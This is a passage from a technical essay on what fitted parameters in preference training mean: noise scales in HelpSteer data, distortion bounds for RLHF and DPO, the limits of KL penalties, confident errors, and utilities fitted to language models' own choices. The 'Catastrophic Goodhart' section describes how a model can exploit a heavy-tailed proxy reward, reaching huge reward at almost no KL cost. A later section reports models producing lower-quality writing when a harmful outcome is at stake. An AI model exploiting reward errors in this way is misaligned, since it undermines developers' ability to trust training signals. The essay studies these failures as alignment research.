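With all three margins at 1, the result is −1/q, which gives us q. With margins of 1, 1 and 2, the result is zero for every q. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, the margins identify the scale if and only if no set of scores, one per answer, reproduces every margin as a difference. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce the margins 1, 1 and 2, so those margins do not identify the scale.

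Under this rule, ratings leave the scale undetermined if they add like differences in quality, with two small steps making one larger one. Ratings can determine the scale only if they don't add this way and we trust each one as an exact threshold.

Real datasets rarely meet the condition. Excluding comparisons of an answer with itself, it holds for 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3 and none of the 6,765 in HelpSteer2, mostly because a typical prompt has only one pair of answers. The datasets also record only choices and ratings, not the values inside the sigmoid, which the theorem assumes are known.

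### What the fitted scale responds to

Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit one function that predicts q from features of the prompt. They divide the prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models, each on four of the groups. Each model supplies log-ratio gaps for the group it wasn't trained on. They train a small network to output q by minimising the subtract-first loss on these gaps. They limit q to between 0.5 and 2 and, by convention, set its unit by fixing its geometric mean at 1.

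The signal therefore combines human strength ratings with another model's gaps, and it doesn't measure how much annotators disagree. A smaller q lowers the loss when beta × Delta exceeds the margin, and a larger q lowers it when beta × Delta falls short. A prompt on which all annotators agree can get a large q because the auxiliary model hasn't learned the preference. In an earlier version that learned the scale and the policy together, most gaps fell short of their margins, and the average q reached 1.99, almost the upper limit.

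Answer length can also distort the scale. Suppose every pair for two prompts has a margin of 2, and both answers in a pair have the same length. On the first prompt, half the pairs have answers of 50 tokens and half have answers of 150. On the second, the lengths are 75 and 125. Suppose the auxiliary model's gap per token is the same everywhere, and beta × Delta equals the margin at 100 tokens. Since Delta adds up over tokens, beta × Delta is 1 or 3 on the first prompt and 1.5 or 2.5 on the second. Without the penalty that pulls q towards 1, the best scales are 1.41 and 0.71. The first prompt looks twice as noisy as the second, although the annotators behaved identically. Dividing each answer's log-ratio by its length removes this difference.

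The version with length normalisation worked best. The table shows results for 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. A reward model judged the comparisons with DPO on 800 prompts, and GPT-4.1 judged AlpacaEval, which adjusts scores for length.

| Method | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | – | 16.4% |
| Margins, q = 1 | 54.8% | 15.7% |
| Margins, learned q, divide first | 53.3% | 15.8% |
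| Margins, learned q, subtract first | 55.8% | 17.0% |
| Length-normalised, q = 1 | 56.6% | 17.8% |
| Length-normalised, learned q, subtract first | 65.3% | 21.6% |

With length normalisation, the model that learned the scale q beat the model with q fixed at 1 in a direct comparison 57.7% of the time (95% interval 54.3% to 61.0%). The interval accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs, because each method was trained only once.

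The table doesn't show where it is best to put q, because the two forms without length normalisation used different fitted scales. The subtract-first model's scale came from a 1-billion-parameter model. When the smaller models used the same scale, subtracting first did slightly better on one set of prompts and slightly worse on another.

### Do the values match annotators' agreement?

Khorasani and colleagues compared HelpSteer3's strength ratings with agreement between annotators. For each pair, they set aside one annotator's rating. If the other annotators all preferred the same answer, the researchers recorded whether the held-out annotator agreed.

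| Average strength of the other ratings | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Annotators agree more when ratings are stronger, but perfect agreement across 3,929 votes is suspicious. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues dropped pairs whose retained ratings spanned more than two points. If HelpSteer3 used the same filter, a dissenting vote could survive only when all the other votes were "slightly better" (1), because even the mildest dissent (−1) is three points from 2. Disagreement would then appear only in the first row, as it does here. Even without a filter, the check would test the ratings, not the fitted q. As Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge, it also can't distinguish a larger reward gap from less noise.

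Another of their experiments bears more directly on the confidence reading. They trained a network to predict how much annotators' ratings of a pair varied, and used its predictions as the scale. On prompts the network hadn't seen, its predictions were almost uncorrelated with the actual variation. The correlation was 0.015 when the network used only the prompt and 0.027 when it also used the answers.

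Yet a 1-billion-parameter model trained with the prompt-only scale beat DPO in 56.0% of comparisons on 400 prompts, where it was the best of five variants, and in 54.4% on another 800. With the same margins and q = 1, the figures were 50.5% and 50.6%. So a scale that barely predicts disagreement still raised the win rate by 5.5 and 3.8 points. Changing q also changes which pairs influence training most, which could help regardless of what q represents. Assigning the fitted scales to prompts at random would show whether it matters which prompt gets which value. If the scale measures confidence, its values should also predict how often new annotators agree on the same pairs, after accounting for the size of the reward gap.

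## How misreading the parameters changes conclusions about alignment

A developer who only wants a higher win rate can use a fitted scale without knowing what it measures. But its meaning matters when someone uses it as evidence about what users want, how much damage a bad reward can do, which training method is safer, or what a language model values.

### Do fitted rewards show how much people care?

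A reward model can score answer A well above answer B because people strongly prefer A or because their choices contain little noise. Concluding from the gap that people would be much better off with A assumes that everyone has the same noise scale, so that only a stronger preference can produce a larger gap.

Suppose half of a product's users think A is much better than B but judge quickly, while the other half slightly prefer B and judge very carefully.

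| | Utility of A minus B | Noise scale s | d/s | Picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried half | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 69% |
| Careful half | −0.2 | 0.05 | −4 | 2% |

Together the labelers pick A only 35% of the time, so the fitted reward gap is 0.60 in favour of B. With a balanced reference policy and lambda = 0.1, the optimal model produces B about 410 times as often as A, even though average utility would be 0.3 higher with A. More labels would make the estimate of the reward gap more precise, but that gap does not measure the difference in average utility.

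Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how large such losses can get. They define

distortion = highest average utility any allowed model could reach / average utility of the trained model,

and take the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility they could have had. Each user gives every answer a utility between 0 and 1, and picks A over B with probability sigmoid(beta × (utility of A − utility of B)). Gölz and colleagues call this beta a temperature, but it is the rationality coefficient, 1/s.

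Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 gives beta a meaning it doesn't have in an ordinary reward model. Since two utilities can't differ by more than 1, beta is the largest log-odds any user can have of preferring one answer to another. If users would pick the worst possible answer over the best 1% of the time, beta is log 99, or about 4.6.

With one comparison per user and no KL limit, no method can guarantee a distortion below

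(beta/2) × (1 + e^(−beta)) / (1 − e^(−beta)),

which is 2.34 at beta = 4.6. Nash learning from human feedback matches this bound. It looks for a model whose answers hold their own, on average, against those of any other allowed model. The usual combination of a reward model and reinforcement learning (RLHF) has a distortion of at least roughly beta when beta is large, and at most the square of the expression above, or 5.5 at beta = 4.6. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting.

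Some loss is unavoidable even when all users are equally consistent. Suppose 19% of users give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the other 81% give A 0 and every other answer 0.1. At beta = 4.6, the first group picks A over an alternative 99% of the time, and the second group picks the alternative 61% of the time. Every pair of answers then splits about 50–50, so the comparisons can't be used to identify A as the better answer, although its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other. The first group's preference is ten times as strong, but it moves the choice rate only about four times as far from 50%, because the sigmoid flattens as the utility gap grows.

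The bound gets worse as beta rises. It is close to 1 when choices are nearly random and grows roughly as beta/2. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, and Skalse and colleagues found that noisy choices then reveal more about rewards than choices without mistakes. Someone who reads beta as annotator quality would wrongly expect the bound to improve as beta rises.

A KL limit can make RLHF much worse. In a construction from Gölz and colleagues, most users give answer C a utility of 1, A a utility of 1/beta, and B a utility of 0. A minority gives B a utility of 1 and A and C a utility of 0. Almost all comparisons involve C, but the reference policy almost never writes C, so the KL limit leaves a choice between A and B. With beta = 4.6 and a minority of 4%, B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so the reward model scores B above A. Training then favours B, whose average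 utility is 0.04, over A, whose average utility is 0.21. At beta = 10, the same construction can reduce average utility by a factor of about 640.

If users compared A and B directly, 70% would pick A. Nash learning uses that comparison, and its bound stays the same under any KL limit. These results describe worst cases, though, and Gölz and colleagues don't settle how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers come from the reference policy.

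Even the bound for Nash learning assumes that all users share one beta. In the example with the hurried and careful halves, if we shrink the careful half's preference from 0.2 to 0.001 and reduce its noise scale in proportion, the choices stay the same and B still wins, but A's average utility can be 800 times B's. Using one beta for everyone therefore means assuming that people who choose more consistently care more.

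To support a claim about how much people care, researchers would need to know which choices came from the same annotator and measure the stakes separately, for instance by asking how long people would wait for the better answer. If groups with larger fitted gaps also accept longer waits, the gaps are some evidence of how strongly people hold their preferences. Comparing the groups still requires assuming that waiting a minute is equally burdensome for each.

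### Does a KL penalty limit the harm from a wrong reward?

Developers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the harm from a wrong reward, expecting it to keep the trained model close to a reference policy that behaved acceptably. This combines the prior-strength reading of lambda with an assumption that a model can't exploit the reward's errors much without a large divergence from the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this assumption can fail for every positive lambda.

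The proxy reward can be modeled as true utility plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of very large values falls at least as fast as some exponential, as in the normal curve, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential, as in stock-market returns.

Suppose we raise the reference policy's probability of a reward above some threshold t to 10/t and scale down the probabilities of the other answers evenly. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward, whatever t is, but the resulting KL divergence depends on the tail of the reward distribution. The table gives this divergence when the reference policy's reward exceeds t with probability t^(−3), which is heavy-tailed, and e^(−t), which is light-tailed.

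| Threshold t | Share of answers above t after the change | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the divergence goes to zero while the gain in reward remains. A model can therefore get an arbitrarily large proxy reward with almost no penalty. The exact solution derived earlier doesn't exist in this case, because the normalising constant Z is infinite for every lambda.

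The "catastrophe" in the title is that true utility ends up no better than the reference policy's, despite an enormous proxy reward. If true utility is light-tailed, a vanishing divergence keeps it close to its value under the reference policy. The penalty then prevents a disaster, but a high reward at low divergence isn't evidence that true utility has improved.

If the harm from single answers is heavy-tailed, a small divergence does not limit even the average harm. The construction works for harm as well as reward, so a model could behave normally in 99% of its answers, have a divergence of 0.15, and still do great harm on average.

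A KL limit does give a guarantee when harm has a known maximum. If harm is measured from 0 to 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the rise in average harm to sqrt(KL/2). That is 0.27 at a divergence of 0.15, but at 2 or more the bound covers the whole scale and guarantees nothing. The better of Kruzhilov's two UltraFeedback runs had a divergence of 0.28 per token, or 56 for a 200-token answer.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and true utility are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as lambda approaches zero. For any given penalty, a sufficiently weaker one therefore yields higher true utility.

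This result requires the error to be independent of true utility. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward equals true utility except for mediocre answers, those with utilities between −1 and 1, whose rewards include a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4. Almost all answers with extremely high rewards are then mediocre ones with large positive errors, because answers good enough to earn such rewards without error are far rarer. Kwa and colleagues say that the average true utility of these high-reward answers approaches 0 as the reward threshold rises. It should approach 1, because answers near the top of the mediocre range need a smaller error to reach the threshold, but in either case quality stops improving.

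Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for inputs that the larger model scored too highly. The highest-scoring one received 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using that input in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

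That is good evidence against the heavy-tailed failure in this model, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible inputs. The result doesn't mean the KL penalty makes a flawed reward safe. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall as optimization continued, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this happened because errors and true utility were not independent.

A developer who wants to rely on the penalty should have people grade the highest-scoring answers, where errors matter most. It also helps to record each answer's log-ratio as well as the average. In the heavy-tailed example with t = 1,000, the average log-ratio is 0.15, but 99% of answers have a log-ratio of about −0.01 and 1% have a log-ratio of about 16. Clipping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it creates an error if the real stakes have no limit, as in trading.

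### Is a method safer if it wins at the same beta?

Models trained with the same beta can end up at very different distances from the reference policy. Comparing two training methods at the same beta is therefore not necessarily a fair test, though papers often treat it as one.

*The Alignment Paradox* studies confident errors, which are wrong answers to factual questions where the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities is at least 0.95. On 22,267 questions, chat models from five families made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base models. The paper attributes part of this difference to preference losses that keep widening the gap between answers. Its remedy caps beta × Delta in the DPO loss, with a lower cap when the reference policy is uncertain. Once a pair reaches the cap, it stops contributing to the gradient.

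To test robustness, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on 3,000 pairs for one epoch at three values of beta. Before this training, the model made 1,615 confident errors and had a margin of 3.61. Margin here means the difference between the model's raw scores for its two most likely first tokens.

| beta | Errors, DPO | Errors, capped | Margin, DPO | Margin, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
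| 0.05 | 1,701 | 1,599 | 4.07 | 3.69 |
| 0.10 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 3.90 | 3.69 |
| 0.20 | 1,595 | 1,593 | 3.79 | 3.69 |

The sweep shows that, for this model and this length of training, the capped method's error count barely changes over a fourfold range of beta, but not that the method is safer than DPO at every beta. Its advantage shrinks from 102 errors to 39 and then to 2, and at beta = 0.20, DPO makes fewer confident errors than the model it started from. A difference of 2 means little, because another DPO run, apparently with the same settings as the one at beta = 0.10, made 1,641 errors instead of 1,630.

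The capped models may have done better just because they changed less. Their margins rose by about 0.08 from the starting model, while DPO's rose by 0.46, 0.29 and 0.18. DPO with a larger beta or fewer steps might therefore do as well, but we can't check because the sweep includes no KL measurements. Margin also doesn't fully explain the results, because DPO on a different preference dataset had a smaller margin (3.67) but a larger number of confident errors (1,718).

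The paper also describes the capped method as independent of beta, but the cap applies to beta × Delta, so a cap of 3 stops Delta at 60 when beta = 0.05 and at 15 when beta = 0.20. The error counts may not stay flat outside the tested range. In Kruzhilov's sweep over a 600-fold range, divergence first rose and then fell, a pattern that a fourfold range could easily miss.

We also can't tell from this sweep whether the tenfold increase in confident errors depends on beta, because the sweep started from a chat model that already had most of those errors.

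The paper's largest result comes after eight epochs of training, when DPO made 2,409 confident errors and the capped method made 1,559, a reduction of 35%. But DPO had made only 1,630 after one epoch, with the same accuracy as the capped method, so few developers would have trained it longer. The capped method's best result, 1,480 errors after ten epochs, is 9% fewer than DPO's after one. Over ten epochs, DPO's accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%, while the capped method's stayed at 47.6%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the cap makes overlong training less harmful, but weaker evidence that it improves on well-tuned DPO.

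A fairer comparison would train each method at several betas, save checkpoints, and plot confident errors against KL divergence. If one method makes fewer errors at every divergence, it has a real advantage. If both follow the same curve, they differ only in how far they move the model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell made this kind of comparison for DPO with an offset, using reward in place of errors.

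The plot should also show the gain from training, such as the win rate, because a method that leaves the model unchanged adds no errors. Gölz and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their definition of distortion by comparing every method with the best model within a fixed KL budget, rather than within the divergence that method used. Otherwise, a method that returned the reference policy unchanged would get a perfect score.

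Even when two methods have the same average divergence, one may change every answer slightly while the other changes a few answers drastically. A safety comparison should therefore also look at the worst answers.

### Do fitted utilities show how strongly a model holds its values?

Researchers also fit choice models to language models' own answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving $10 or a fall in global poverty. They usually asked each question ten times and varied the order of the options. They then gave every outcome a normally distributed utility with its own mean and spread, so that

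P(model picks x over y) = Φ((mean of x − mean of y) / sqrt(spread of x² + spread of y²)),

where Φ is the normal curve's counterpart to the sigmoid.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and those choices formed fewer cycles. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in language models, and reported that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. The formula's high accuracy supports the claim that the model consistently picks some outcomes over others. Claims about how strongly it prefers them also depend on the scale and the spreads.

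The scale is arbitrary, as in Fang and colleagues' reward model, because the choices depend only on the ratio of the means to the spreads. In a language model, that ratio depends partly on the sampling temperature, which the researcher sets. The temperature divides the model's raw scores before the model chooses a token. With the same weights, a model that picks x 75% of the time at temperature 1 picks it 90% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 63% at temperature 2.

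Mazeika and colleagues tested several temperatures and found that the fitted means correlated above 0.99. But correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would be just as high if every preference had become half as strong relative to the noise. The test supports a stable ranking with stable relative spacing, but it doesn't establish how strong the preferences are.

An outcome may have a large spread because the model's choices vary from sample to sample, because the wording is ambiguous, or because the outcome does well against some alternatives and badly against others in a way that no single utility can capture. A large spread therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model holds a value weakly.

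Some of the noise depends on the order of the options. When GPT-4o compared $3,000 with a car, it picked whichever came first. At $10,000 it picked the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it picked the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always picking the first option indicates indifference, and averaging the two orders improved predictions of other choices.

Averaging the choice rates across both orders can also hide a preference. Suppose a model favours the first option by 3 log-odds and favours x by 0.5. It picks x 97% of the time when x comes first and 8% when x comes second. The average is 52%, which implies a preference of only 0.09 log-odds. Averaging the log-odds instead would recover the 0.5.

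The exchange rates don't depend on the overall scale, but they have a different weakness. For each kind of good, Mazeika and colleagues fitted

utility of N units = a × log N + b.

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between lives is e^((difference in b) / a). A rate of 10 to 1 requires the difference in b to be 2.3 times a. With a = 1 and spreads of 1, a model with this rate would choose to save one life in the favoured country over one life in the other country 95% of the time. With a = 0.1 and the same spreads, it would do so only 56% of the time. A model whose utility rises only slowly with the number of lives saved can therefore have an extreme exchange rate and a very weak preference.

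Forcing a choice can also create an apparent hierarchy. In an experiment in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), GPT-4o valued lives in different countries equally when it could give a neutral answer, but ranked the countries when it couldn't. If a model breaks ties the same way every time, the fitted gap will be large even though the model would have chosen neither. But training may have taught GPT-4o to give the neutral answer to such questions, so that answer doesn't prove it has no preference.

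Another test is whether the utilities predict anything besides more choices of the same kind. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models and used them to predict 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was judged best. Other language models compared the pieces of writing without knowing which outcome was at stake.

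| Comparison | Share of wins for the first condition |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high vs one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort vs none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% |

The interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the models' own preferences had no clear effect on the quality of their work. The other rows show that quality could change and that the judges could detect the change. The results are strong evidence against treating fitted utilities as a measure of motivation on such tasks. They don't show that the models have no values, since an assistant might consider it right to work equally hard whoever benefits. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, so the utilities predict some other choices.

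Stated amounts allow a stricter test of preference strength. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, a $20 payment should make up for swapping the first for the second. They found that no single utility function fitted the models' answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, but researchers could run the same check on a model's own.

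Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated values and decision errors together from three games in which a player's own payoff can conflict with other people's payoffs or the environment. Their method allows for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating moves and occasional random choices, so it doesn't treat every odd move as a preference. Preferences fitted to standard questionnaires didn't consistently predict play in the games, but statistical models fitted to one game helped predict behaviour in the others. Prediction across situations is better evidence of a lasting value than a close fit to one set of forced choices. To show how strongly a language model holds that value, researchers would also have to vary what the model gives up for it and find the point where its choice changes.
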